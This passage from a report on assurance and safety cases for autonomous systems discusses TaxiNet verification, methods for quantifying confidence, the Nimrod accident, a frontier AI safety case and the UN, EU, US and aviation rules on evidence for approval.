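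Even 128 pixels allow a vast number of images, and most look nothing like a runway. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a second network to generate runway images. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation in the image, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Joining the two networks gives a single function from four numbers to a steering angle, and existing tools can analyse that function. The researchers proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards the centre within a few seconds, for every image the generator can produce.

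That set of images is narrow because the generator learned from 10,000 simulated pictures of one 200-metre stretch of runway. The generator is also unlikely to reproduce any of those pictures exactly, so the proof may not strictly cover even them. Katz and colleagues measured how far each training picture was from the nearest image the generator could produce. This shows how closely the generator approximates the training pictures, but it does not extend the proof to images the generator cannot produce.

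Five years later, in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett trained an image model that reproduces unseen taxiing pictures with about a fifth less error. They measured image quality for the taxiing system but ran their new verification method only on a braking car. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the image model to the camera it replaces.

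Sampling avoids the need for an image model. Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, tested a small TaxiNet in the simulator and added random noise to every pixel. The aircraft started 5 metres off the centreline and had to be within 1 metre of it, with a probability of at least 90%, after taxiing 100 metres. The number of runs came from a standard inequality. To estimate the probability to within *ε*, with a chance of at most *β* of being further out, one needs

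*n* ≥ ln(2/*β*) / (2*ε*²)

With *ε* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.001, this gives 381 runs, which took two hours. The system failed to meet the goal, so the researchers calculated how much wider the limit would have to be. In 90% of the runs, the aircraft finished within 1.9 metres, but this estimate may be off by 10 percentage points, so the true probability could be as low as 80%. A more cautious method uses the worst result from 126 runs, which was 2.25 metres, and gives 99.9% confidence that the aircraft will finish within that distance at least 90% of the time.

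### Measuring assurance while the aircraft taxis

An assurance case normally provides a single assessment before release. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) added a numerical measure of assurance that changes while the aircraft is moving. The paper studied a similar taxiing system for an uncrewed aircraft, with a network of about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. The claim was that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline, a performance objective based on professional pilots' judgement.

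The method uses a dynamic Bayesian network, a probability model that updates its estimate of something hidden as new observations arrive. Here it estimates the aircraft's true position from the neural network's estimates, the camera image and a check for unusual images. It also predicts about two seconds ahead, roughly the time the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit. In one simulated run, the model gave a probability of about 95% that the aircraft was within the limit. If the probability of being outside it reaches 30%, the claim no longer counts as supported. This threshold is a compromise between safety and stopping too often. The system uses these probabilities to decide whether the aircraft should continue, slow down or stop.

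The most informative test used weather and times of day that were missing from the training data of both the network and the Bayesian model. One network was trained only on clear weather. Under an overcast sky at 12:15 pm, its own estimates detected 1% of the cases where the aircraft was more than 2 metres off the line. The Bayesian model detected 99% of them, but it also raised an alarm in 20% of the cases where the aircraft was within the limit. In clear weather at 11:45 am, the network's estimates detected 20% of the cases beyond the limit and the Bayesian model detected 80%.

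These results are encouraging for the monitor, but they also show a serious weakness in the network. When the sky changed, the network's estimates became almost useless for detecting a violation, a much larger drop in performance than the narrow intervals around the measured error rates would allow for. The results are also a reason to test the monitor in every new condition, since the model missed one violation in five on a clear morning.

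### One case, as an illustration

The table below combines these results into a single case that the aircraft stays on the taxiway and close to its centreline. The case is only an illustration. The results come from different networks, so a real case could not combine them, and nobody has proposed this one for approval.

| Claim | Basis | Network studied | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| With correct estimates, the controller keeps the aircraft safe | Proof about a coarse model; simulation | None | Supported by both |
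| A monitor of the estimates prevents every failure | Proof about the same model | Any | Supported if the aircraft moves as modelled |
| The network's errors rarely lead to a failure | Image data and a Markov chain | 24 layers | Contradicted: about 2% per decision, or 1% with a monitor |
| The aircraft reaches the centreline and stays within 1.5 metres | Simulation | Retrained TaxiNet | Contradicted: false in 14% of runs |
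| The system detects when it is more than 2 metres off | Simulated images | About 100 layers | Partly supported: 80% to 100% of violations in unseen conditions |
| The aircraft stays on the runway for every image in a defined set | Proof | 8 by 16 pixels | Supported for generated images of one stretch of runway |
| The real aircraft moves as the models assume | None | – | Unsupported |
| Simulated images are close enough to those of the real camera | None | – | Unsupported |
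| Stopping is safe wherever the monitor orders it | None | – | Unsupported |
| The system works at night, in snow and at other airports | None | – | Unsupported |

The first row shows how proof and simulation can reinforce each other. The model checker found no failures when perception was perfect, and the simulator runs met the requirement when the researchers supplied the true position. The proof relied on a crude model of the aircraft's motion and the simulation on a limited number of runs, so the two results together are stronger evidence than either alone. They would be stronger still if both teams had studied the same controller and the same limits.

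There are two ways to argue from these claims that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. The first relies on the network being accurate enough, which the image data contradict. The second relies on the monitor that checks the network's estimates, so the network's accuracy affects only how often the aircraft stops, not safety. The safety claim then depends on how the aircraft moves and whether it can stop safely, and both are unsupported. An aircraft that halts on an active runway may be in more danger than one 3 metres off the centreline.

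Some of the gaps would be fairly easy to fill. Engineers could measure how a real aircraft responds to steering commands in a crosswind and on a wet surface, then repeat the proof with a model that allows for the worst measured drift. Simulation can help them choose the images. The results at the intersection and in the afternoon sun show which situations the error tables should list separately, so that a good average does not hide poor performance in them.

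A claim about other airports and lighting is harder to support because runways differ in their markings, surroundings and intersections. Recent work still covers little of this variety. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (2026) introduces a different vision system for taxiing and tests it on simulated images of one Ohio airport between 9 am and 3 pm, leaving other lighting and weather to future work. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) replaces the aircraft with a simulated robot that follows a line. Until someone tests the same network on images from real cameras at several airports, a developer could defend a claim about at most one simulated runway in daylight. For the retrained TaxiNet, even that claim would have to exclude the intersection.

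## How is confidence in a whole case judged?

The illustrative case for TaxiNet fails because several of its claims have no support. A case is harder to judge when every claim has good support but none is certain. Suppose a case holds only if all twenty of its claims are true, and engineers are 99% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all twenty are true is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

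Engineers can calculate limits on confidence in a whole case even if its claims are not independent. If each of twenty claims carries 1% doubt, confidence in the case is at worst 80%, because doubts that never overlap add up to 20%. At best, the doubts coincide completely and confidence is 99%. To guarantee 95%, engineers would need 99.75% confidence in each claim.

The 82% and 80% figures don't account for subclaims missing from the case. In the delivery robot's first case, every subclaim was true but the top claim was false, because nobody had considered a running child. The author can add a side-claim that the list of subclaims is complete and assign it a confidence, although that number is a guess about things nobody has thought of. If it is 90%, the 82% falls to 74% and the 80% to 70%.

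### Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer belief

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain statements in which arrows show which statements affect which others. Engineers estimate how likely each statement is to be true for every combination of true and false among the statements that point to it. Software then calculates the remaining probabilities. The network's main advantage is that it can represent a shared cause of error.

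For example, engineers might use two simulated test campaigns to look for a flaw in the robot's detector. If the simulator is accurate, each campaign has a 1% chance of missing the flaw. If it is inaccurate, each has a 40% chance. The engineers are 90% confident that it is accurate, so each campaign has a 4.9% chance of missing the flaw overall. Because both campaigns depend on the same simulator, the chance that both miss the flaw is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.4², or 1.6%. This is nearly seven times the 0.24% obtained by multiplying the two 4.9% figures.

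The method's weakness is that it needs many estimates. A statement that depends on five yes-or-no statements needs 32 probabilities, and engineers rarely have data for most of them.

Dempster-Shafer theory lets engineers leave some of their belief uncommitted. An engineer with one weak test might put 60% on "the brakes are adequate", nothing on "the brakes are inadequate", and leave 40% open. With an ordinary probability of 60%, the other 40% would have to go on "inadequate", although the test gave no reason to think so. If a second, independent test justifies putting 50% on "adequate" and leaving 50% open, combining the two tests reduces the open share to 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% and raises belief to 80%.

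The standard rule for combining evidence can give odd results when tests conflict. If one test gives 90% support for "adequate" and another gives 90% support for "inadequate", the rule discards the conflicting combinations and rescales the rest, which gives about 47% for each and leaves only 5% open. A safety engineer would want to find out why the tests disagree before calculating anything.

### Soundness first, then doubts

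Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that no single number can express confidence in a case. Their method begins with a yes-or-no judgement of whether the argument is sound. In a sound argument, every claim has support, every step follows, and each item of evidence carries enough weight.

People may be confident in a claim before they see the evidence, so a high probability afterwards does not show that the evidence has weight. Suppose engineers are 95% confident that a robot is safe before a simulated test. If a safe robot would pass 99% of the time and an unsafe one 90% of the time, a pass raises their confidence only to 95.4%. If an unsafe robot would pass just 10% of the time, a pass raises it to 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend looking for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false. They expect reviewers to judge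 this without a fixed numerical threshold.

Reviewers also look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt part of a case. There are three kinds, shown here for the robot:

- A rebutting defeater challenges a claim: in one trial, the robot hit a dummy.
- An undermining defeater challenges the evidence: engineers did all the brake tests with new brake pads.
- An undercutting defeater challenges the step from evidence to claim: the street recordings come from dry days, so they contain hardly any umbrellas.

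The team may be able to refute a defeater with an argument and evidence. If not, it must change the case or the robot. Until the team resolves the defeater, the affected claim and every claim above it count as unsupported. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to record refuted defeaters as well, because later reviewers are likely to have the same doubts.

Some doubts remain however hard the team works. A system may tolerate two simultaneous faults, and experience may suggest that two is enough, but a third fault is always possible. Bloomfield and Rushby sort such residual doubts by risk, meaning likelihood multiplied by the harm that could follow:

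| Level | Meaning | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One such doubt is above the tolerable limit | Remove or reduce it; the case cannot be accepted with it |
| Minor | One is tolerable, but many together might not be | Track the total |
| Negligible | Even many of the same kind are tolerable together | Record it |

The middle level matters most for autonomous vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many different causes of error, each very rare, can together make a car's vision system misread scenes quite often. If 200 such causes each affect one drive in 10,000, together they affect up to 2% of drives. The harm may still be small if the system reads the next camera frame correctly.

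The review ends with a "sentencing statement", in which the reviewers give their decision and explain why they trust it. They state that they understand the system, can follow the reasoning from evidence to claim, and have actively explored doubts.

Probabilities have only a supporting role in this method. If every step of an argument has three subclaims and a side-claim, an argument four levels deep rests on 256 claims. If confidence in each is 99%, multiplying them gives less than 8% confidence in the top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby know that such figures are inconsistent with the good record of modern aircraft, and they use the numbers mainly to find weak points and compare versions of a case.

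This is a problem for conservative Bayesian inference, which can greatly reduce the number of test miles needed if developers start with about 90% confidence in the design. An assurance case is the natural source for that figure, but Bloomfield and Rushby concede that it may be hard to reach with their calculations. They expect the final figure of 90% to be an overall human judgement.

### Counterexamples to the calculations

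Graydon and Holloway tested twelve methods at NASA for *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017). Five methods used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related theory, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced each proposal's own example, then changed it slightly and checked whether the result was still plausible.

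They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable, so none of the three passed the test. Bloomfield and Rushby overstate the result in their 2022 report when they say all twelve can give implausible answers.

Six methods could hide missing or unfavourable evidence. For example, if a case covers ten equally important hazards, with 99% confidence about nine and no evidence about the tenth, a weighted average still gives 89%. A reviewer who saw only that number might approve a robot even though nobody had tested its brakes.

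Three methods gave answers that depended on how the author divided the hazards. Under simple multiplication, for instance, a single hazard given 95% confidence contributes 95%. If the author splits it into five narrower hazards at 95% each, the contribution falls to 77%, although the robot and the evidence are the same. Three methods also had faults specific to their design.

Graydon and Holloway found little evidence to support the quantitative methods. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged short arguments on a five-point scale. The method's answers typically differed from theirs by 0.7 to 1.1 points, about as much as the students' own answers varied when they judged the same argument twice. But the experimenters tuned and tested the method on the same answers, which makes it look more accurate than it is. Thirteen of 21 safety experts agreed that another method would make assessments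 more accurate, but they had only watched a presentation about it. Graydon and Holloway concluded that quantitative methods need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for approving a critical system.

Bloomfield and Rushby replied that the methods were trying to do two jobs at once, checking the logic of a case and measuring confidence in it. Probability is poorly suited to the first job, so Assurance 2.0 does it separately. In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby also stopped recommending multiplication and the addition of doubts for general use, because both mostly ignore the shape of the argument. Their new rules depend on why a claim has several subclaims:

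| Relation between the subclaims | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent kinds of evidence for the same claim | Multiply the doubts | 95% and 90% give 99.5% |
| Separate parts of the problem, such as different hazards | Average, weighted by share of the risk | 90%, 95% and 80%, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, give 90.5% |
| One subclaim covers everything the other does | Take the higher figure | 95% and 90% give 95% |
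| Stages that must all succeed | Multiply the confidences, or add the doubts | 95% and 90% give about 85% |

Engineers then multiply the result by their confidence in the side-claim. In the first row, 90% confidence that the two kinds of evidence are independent would reduce 99.5% to about 90%, which is lower than the confidence from the better evidence alone.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not apply to the new method. But the second rule is a weighted average, which on its own would hide an untested hazard just as the older methods did. The soundness check prevents this by rejecting any case with an unsupported claim before anyone calculates an average. This is a good reason to keep the two steps separate, but it also makes the result depend on how well people carry out the soundness check.

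### Assurance 2.0 applied to a frontier AI model

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to the claim that a highly capable general-purpose AI model poses no unacceptable risk of helping cyberattackers. Part of the case is the claim that the developer can take the model offline within seven days of a new type of attack. This allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down.

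The researchers used invented confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence about the three stages, and assumed some doubt about the side-claims. Multiplying the confidences gave 20% confidence that seven days is enough, and summing the doubts gave zero. Reaching 95% would require about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven elements of this small fragment. A full case has many more elements, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures for, say, whether executives would shut down a profitable product. The new rules do not help here, because all three stages must succeed.

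Barrett and colleagues also tried to obtain the individual confidences from a language model. They gave 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini different expert roles and let them revise their estimates over several rounds. For seven of the eight defeaters in the case, the copies estimated a 62% to 73% chance that the defeater was valid. Ten repeats gave similar answers, so the method is reproducible. But copies of one model have the same training and can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

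The exercise also showed that the risk from residual doubts can be hard to estimate. The case relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack, and monitoring might miss some. Assurance 2.0 calls for an estimate of the resulting risk, but it is hard to estimate the harm from an attack that nobody can yet describe. The delivery robot's case has the same problem with encounters that nobody has imagined.

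Barrett and colleagues conclude that the numbers are useful for comparing versions of a case and that producing them improves the case, but they found no trustworthy absolute figure for the top claim. Practitioners are more sceptical. In interviews the paper cites, 13 of 19 practitioners had negative views of quantitative methods, one had a positive view, and five had no clear opinion. Some doubted that a single number could capture a judgement about complicated evidence. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates. Nineteen people are too few to represent the profession, but a method is unlikely to influence many decisions if its intended users distrust it.

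### Scoring a driverless vehicle's case

Developers of driverless vehicles also need a practical way to find the weak parts of a large case. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from researchers at Waymo that works from the bottom up and gives each claim two scores. Procedural support measures whether the company has a properly specified process for the activity behind the claim, and implementation support measures whether it can demonstrate that people followed that process. Reviewers score the status of each item of evidence separately.

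The two scores for a claim can differ widely. A robot company might have an excellent written procedure for testing brakes on wet leaves but no record that anyone has used it. Another might have run many good tests without a written procedure, so nobody could be sure that the next version would be tested the same way. A single combined score would hide which problem each company needs to fix.

A case could score highly throughout and still be missing a claim, such as the one about how fast pedestrians move. Schnelle and colleagues call their method "not conclusive on its own" and present it as a first step towards judging the credibility of a whole case. They intend the results mainly for internal decisions about what to improve.

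*Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026), presented at the SAE World Congress, describes a three-stage method for assessing safety cases. Assessors trace a developer's argument to cases that other experts have reviewed, such as the Open Autonomy template, and use a structured process to judge the quality of the evidence. Wagner has applied the method to several developers' cases while their vehicles were still in development, when gaps are cheaper to fix.

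Comparing a case with a reviewed template should quickly reveal a missing branch, but it works less well for a hazard that the template also omits. Wagner helped write the Open Autonomy template, so assessors with no stake in it should also test the method.

### Software that reviews the argument

The size of a case limits how well people can review it. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) mention in *LLMs as Judges* that a case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who must find the argument in so much material may comment mainly on its presentation.

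One kind of tool applies formal logic. In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) record each statement as an object, a property and an environment, such as "this software is fit for purpose in this airspace". A program turns the statements into logical rules and looks for contradictions and gaps. The paper's example is a case that a student called Tim is a safe driver. It includes the claim that Tim has had no accidents, but a testimonial cited as evidence mentions a minor one. The case also leaves out the condition of Tim's car.

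Murugesan and colleagues applied the method to the autopilot of an open-source drone. The method can show why a claim does not follow, so its findings are easy to check. But a program like this can detect that an argument omits the car only if someone has given it a rule that safe driving requires a sound car.

Language models may have such knowledge without a specific rule. Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules, used these to write instructions, and had four models review cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. They rated the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best and GPT-4.1 came second, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash behind them. The models found some real problems, but they also reported others that didn't exist and made comments too general to help an author. Yu and colleagues concluded that human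 reviewers were still necessary.

All four models are now far behind the best available, so the ranking is weak evidence of what current models can do. The choice of measures is a more lasting limitation. A review can be coherent and informative but still miss a deadly flaw, and none of the three measures tracks the share of real flaws that a review finds.

### The Nimrod safety case and Leveson's critique

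On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct. The danger had existed for decades and came from the combination of the duct, a cooling system added later that kept the duct hot during flight, and the air-to-air refuelling equipment.

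BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that careful work on that case could have revealed the danger and prevented the accident. Instead, the company assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and it left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave described the work as a tick-box exercise marked by incompetence, complacency and cynicism.

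The case also had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had supported the case without reading BAE's reports. Notation and arithmetic would therefore have made little difference.

Haddon-Cave criticised military safety cases more generally for being too long, too often outsourced, and written to satisfy a requirement. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", to focus attention on what might go wrong, and making them short enough for equipment operators to use.

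In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes, because their purpose is to show that a system is safe. She would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in traditional hazard analysis when they look for ways it could cause harm.

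The Nimrod safety case fits her objection well, since the people who wrote it assumed the aircraft was safe and set out to document that. Commercial pressure makes the problem worse, because a team that has spent years on a robot wants to sell it and can easily, without meaning to deceive anyone, choose simulated scenarios that the robot handles well. However, a developer who believes the product is safe could also carry out a hazard analysis carelessly, so changing the question helps only if someone really wants to find the answer.

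### Giving reviewers a reason to find flaws

Barrett and colleagues propose that, as in a court, the developers argue for the system and other people are explicitly assigned to defeat the argument. The team challenges its own case first, followed by specialists from elsewhere in the company and then outsiders. Barrett and colleagues describe an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. A participant thought it helped that the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

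Barrett and colleagues expect the two sides' biases to largely cancel out. That is optimistic if the developer pays the reviewers, controls what they see or can ignore their findings. After Nimrod, a claim of independent review also needs evidence of what the reviewers read, how long they had, what they found and what the developer changed.

Some methods make the search for defeaters central to the case. In eliminative argumentation, engineers list the reasons a claim might be false and accept the claim only after eliminating all of them. This comes close to what Leveson asks for. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a positive argument supported by an active search for defeaters, but the practical difference may be small if the search is serious.

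The number of defeaters is a poor measure of how seriously reviewers searched for them, because trivial variations can inflate the count. Bloomfield and Rushby would instead look at the reviewers' method and how diligently they applied it.

Two teams reviewing a case separately can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain unfound. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws in the robot's case and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the flaws that the first team found, so its 10 may be about half of all flaws, which suggests a total of 20. Together the teams found 16, so about four may remain. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If some flaws are so subtle that both teams tend to miss them, more than four will remain.

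### Do assurance cases reduce accidents?

No controlled study has shown that safety cases improve safety. Leveson noted in 2011 that papers on safety cases mostly offered opinions or advice on how to write one. Ten years later, Habli and colleagues found hardly better evidence. The fall in offshore accidents after Piper Alpha does not settle the question, and Nimrod is a single failure, so it cannot show how often safety cases fail.

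Serious accidents are so rare that it is almost impossible to test directly whether assurance cases reduce them. Suppose 2% of projects without an assurance case have a serious accident, and a good case halves that figure. A trial would need about 2,300 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Few industries have that many comparable systems, and regulators are unlikely to choose projects at random to go without a case.

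Experiments on review are much more feasible. Researchers could plant known flaws in copies of a realistic case, such as a missing hazard, an outdated test or a simulator used outside its valid range. They could then randomly assign reviewers to use Assurance 2.0, a scoring table or an ordinary checklist, and count the planted flaws each group finds and the false alarms it raises. The same experiment could compare current language models with human reviewers.

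## What evidence do regulators of cars, aircraft and medical devices accept?

Regulators have to approve or reject autonomous machines now, without experimental evidence of how well assurance cases work. Car regulators have recently made the safety case central to approval. Aviation authorities rely mainly on graded lists of objectives, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) combines simulation with trials on people.

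### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments agree on vehicle rules, voted for two texts: UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). Their technical requirements are essentially the same. Both cover systems that perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain, including those that may ask a person to take over. They differ in legal force, as Inside Global Tech (2026) explains:

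| | UN Regulation 185 | GTR 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Members include | The EU, Japan and South Korea | The United States, China and Canada |
| Effect | Binding on countries that apply it, which recognise each other's approvals | A template that each country may adopt, in whole or in part |
| Status in early December 2026 | Open to objections | Established on 24 June |

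A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. This is later than reported in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, which said the rules were expected to take effect in about a month.

Twelve parties, including China, the EU and the United States, voted for GTR 26, and three abstained, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules. Each party should now start its own process for adopting the text. A country that finds it cannot do so must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

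The fullest public account of the requirements is Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the January draft. Manufacturers must provide:

- a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for managing safety from development to operation, with regular internal and independent external audits;
- a safety case arguing that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk within a described operational design domain;
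- results from simulation, track tests and real roads;
- in-service monitoring, with reports of safety-relevant events to the authorities;
- a recorder that stores data about the system's operation.

An audit might confirm that the delivery robot's developer reviews every software change and keeps its test records. It would not show that the robot can stop for a running child, which the safety case has to establish. But even a good safety case for today's software gives little reason to trust next month's version unless the company manages changes well.

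Assessors can also run their own tests, which the UN texts call confirmatory testing. Under proposals for the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), they may choose scenarios inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it, and may run them in simulation. If the vehicle has a collision during testing, the manufacturer must find the root cause. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer must show before approval that it has dealt with the cause.

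That last requirement may be hard to meet for an end-to-end system, which consists of a single neural network. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN working group examine such systems separately. Its paper mentions limited insight into how they reach decisions, trouble reproducing their behaviour, and difficulty finding root causes after an accident.

### No numerical pass mark

The UN rules require a vehicle to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver" but do not define that level numerically. Other requirements are equally general, such as the one that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative explained when he presented the drafts in March 2026 that they rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on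 strict tests with pass/fail criteria.

This lets countries with different legal systems apply the same text and leaves manufacturers free to use new technology. Developers would also be tempted to tune their software to a fixed set of tests, a risk even with Waymo's 13,000 scenarios.

Carmakers find the standard too vague. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most manufacturers selling cars in the United States, supported GTR 26 but objected that nobody has defined the careful driver or how to demonstrate equivalence. It also pointed out that the text gives no threshold for "sufficient" validation, so a manufacturer cannot tell when it has tested enough. The alliance proposes measurable criteria for particular scenarios and wants regulators to wait for research on human benchmarks before setting one.

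The lack of a numerical safety threshold matters more under Regulation 185 than under GTR 26, because countries that apply Regulation 185 would generally have to recognise each other's approvals. If two authorities received the same safety case for a robot taxi, with evidence supporting a rate of at most one serious collision per million hours, and only one considered this good enough, the more lenient judgement would prevail. The UN working group has listed the mutual recognition provisions as a topic for review.

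The guidance could narrow such differences, but the spring 2026 proposals do so only in part. They suggest judging test coverage by the operating environment, the vehicle's behaviours, the types of scenario and the rules of the road together. According to a footnote, none of these alone can document coverage reliably. For studies involving people, the proposals encourage manufacturers to show how they calculated the number of participants and advise them not to test only on engineers. For tests of the vehicle's fallback response, however, the proposals remove references to statistical methods and ask manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios in words. This is a loss, because 30 successful tests rule out only failure rates above about 10%, and a verbal justification can easily hide that.

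The guidance adds no new obligations and is not yet final. Governments received a version in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

Even the definitions are still disputed. In May, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. They deferred the question to a later meeting.

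### Three levels of simulator qualification

Manufacturers that rely on simulation must also show that the simulator is credible. An amendment from June 2026, also on GlobalAutoRegs, requires them to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers the credibility rules far too prescriptive because some concern the qualifications of individual staff.

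In November 2026 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a common method for qualifying automated-vehicle simulators, ISO/PAS 34506. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue before it has the broad agreement needed for a full standard. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* lists three levels of qualification: the simulator's performance, its development process, and how people use it.

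Faults can arise at each level. In the small-car study by Lambertenghi and colleagues, the overly sharp left turns were a fault in performance. Calibrating the model on right turns alone, if that caused them, was a fault in the development process. Using a simulator validated on dry pavements to test the delivery robot on wet leaves would be a fault in use, even if the simulator were excellent and its developers careful.

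Manufacturers can submit a qualification under ISO/PAS 34506 as evidence for approval under Regulation 185, but it does not replace the regulation's own requirements or remove the need for paired physical tests. Learned simulators may need further work. A policy manager at Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software that contributed to the specification, hopes the specification will develop to cover the latest simulation methods.

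### European, American, British and Chinese rules

The EU had its own rules four years before the UN vote. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers fully automated vehicles in three uses: transport within a predefined area, transport along a predefined route between fixed points, and automated parking. It remains in force, and its latest version is from March 2026. It combines performance tests with a safety management system, the manufacturer's own safety documentation and reports from vehicles in use. The Commission went beyond tests because of the complexity of automated driving systems.

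Under the EU regulation, risk is unreasonable if it is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This may be a less strict standard than the UN's careful driver, because ordinary traffic includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

An annex to the 2022 text also gives an indicative rate of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use a different measure if they can justify it. By the zero-failure formula, demonstrating this rate from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for a fleet of 100 vehicles running day and night. A new vehicle could not pass such a test, so the figure is useful as a target for the argument in a safety case.

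The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objected to an earlier draft. In its *Response to the draft implementing act on certain automated driving systems (ADS)*, ETSC argued that regulators should set the acceptable level of safety and manufacturers should only have to show that they meet it. With cyclists' and pedestrians' organisations, it also complained that the collision tests assumed unrealistically low maximum speeds for people walking and cycling.

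The United States does not yet have a federal rule that specifically covers the safety of automated driving. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be objective. A safety case is hard to use as such a standard because it depends on an assessor's judgment, and Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not copy GTR 26 into its regulations. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, instead wants standards for particular driving behaviours, with tests to measure them, so that a manufacturer "can know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements" (*US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, Claims Journal, 2026). He aims to finish this work before the current presidential term ends. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, with a possible chapter on safety cases, and is accepting comments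 until July 2027.

Such tests would settle some disputes that a safety case leaves open, such as whether a car stops for a particular school bus at a particular speed. But like any checklist, a set of such tests would cover only the cases it lists.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government has since consulted on a draft. ITS UK, an association for the transport technology industry, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. China is preparing a national regulation based on the draft of GTR 26. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told a UN meeting in January that the regulation has additional and more detailed provisions.

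### Aircraft: objectives that grow with the worst outcome

Aviation authorities base their requirements on the worst effect a failure could have. For airliners, a failure that could destroy the aircraft must have a probability of less than one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this limit from past accident rates. Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems had caused roughly a tenth of them, or about one per 10 million hours. Regulators divided that rate by 100 because they assumed that an airliner might have about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions.

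No one can test software for a billion hours, as Butler and Finelli showed, so DO-178C does not assign failure rates to software. The severity of the worst outcome instead determines how many objectives the developer must meet:

| Worst outcome of a failure | Limit per flight hour for the failure condition | Software level | Objectives | Minimum coverage of the code by tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
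| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | Each condition must independently change a decision |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | Each decision must go both ways |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | Each statement must run |
| Minor | – | D | 26 | None |

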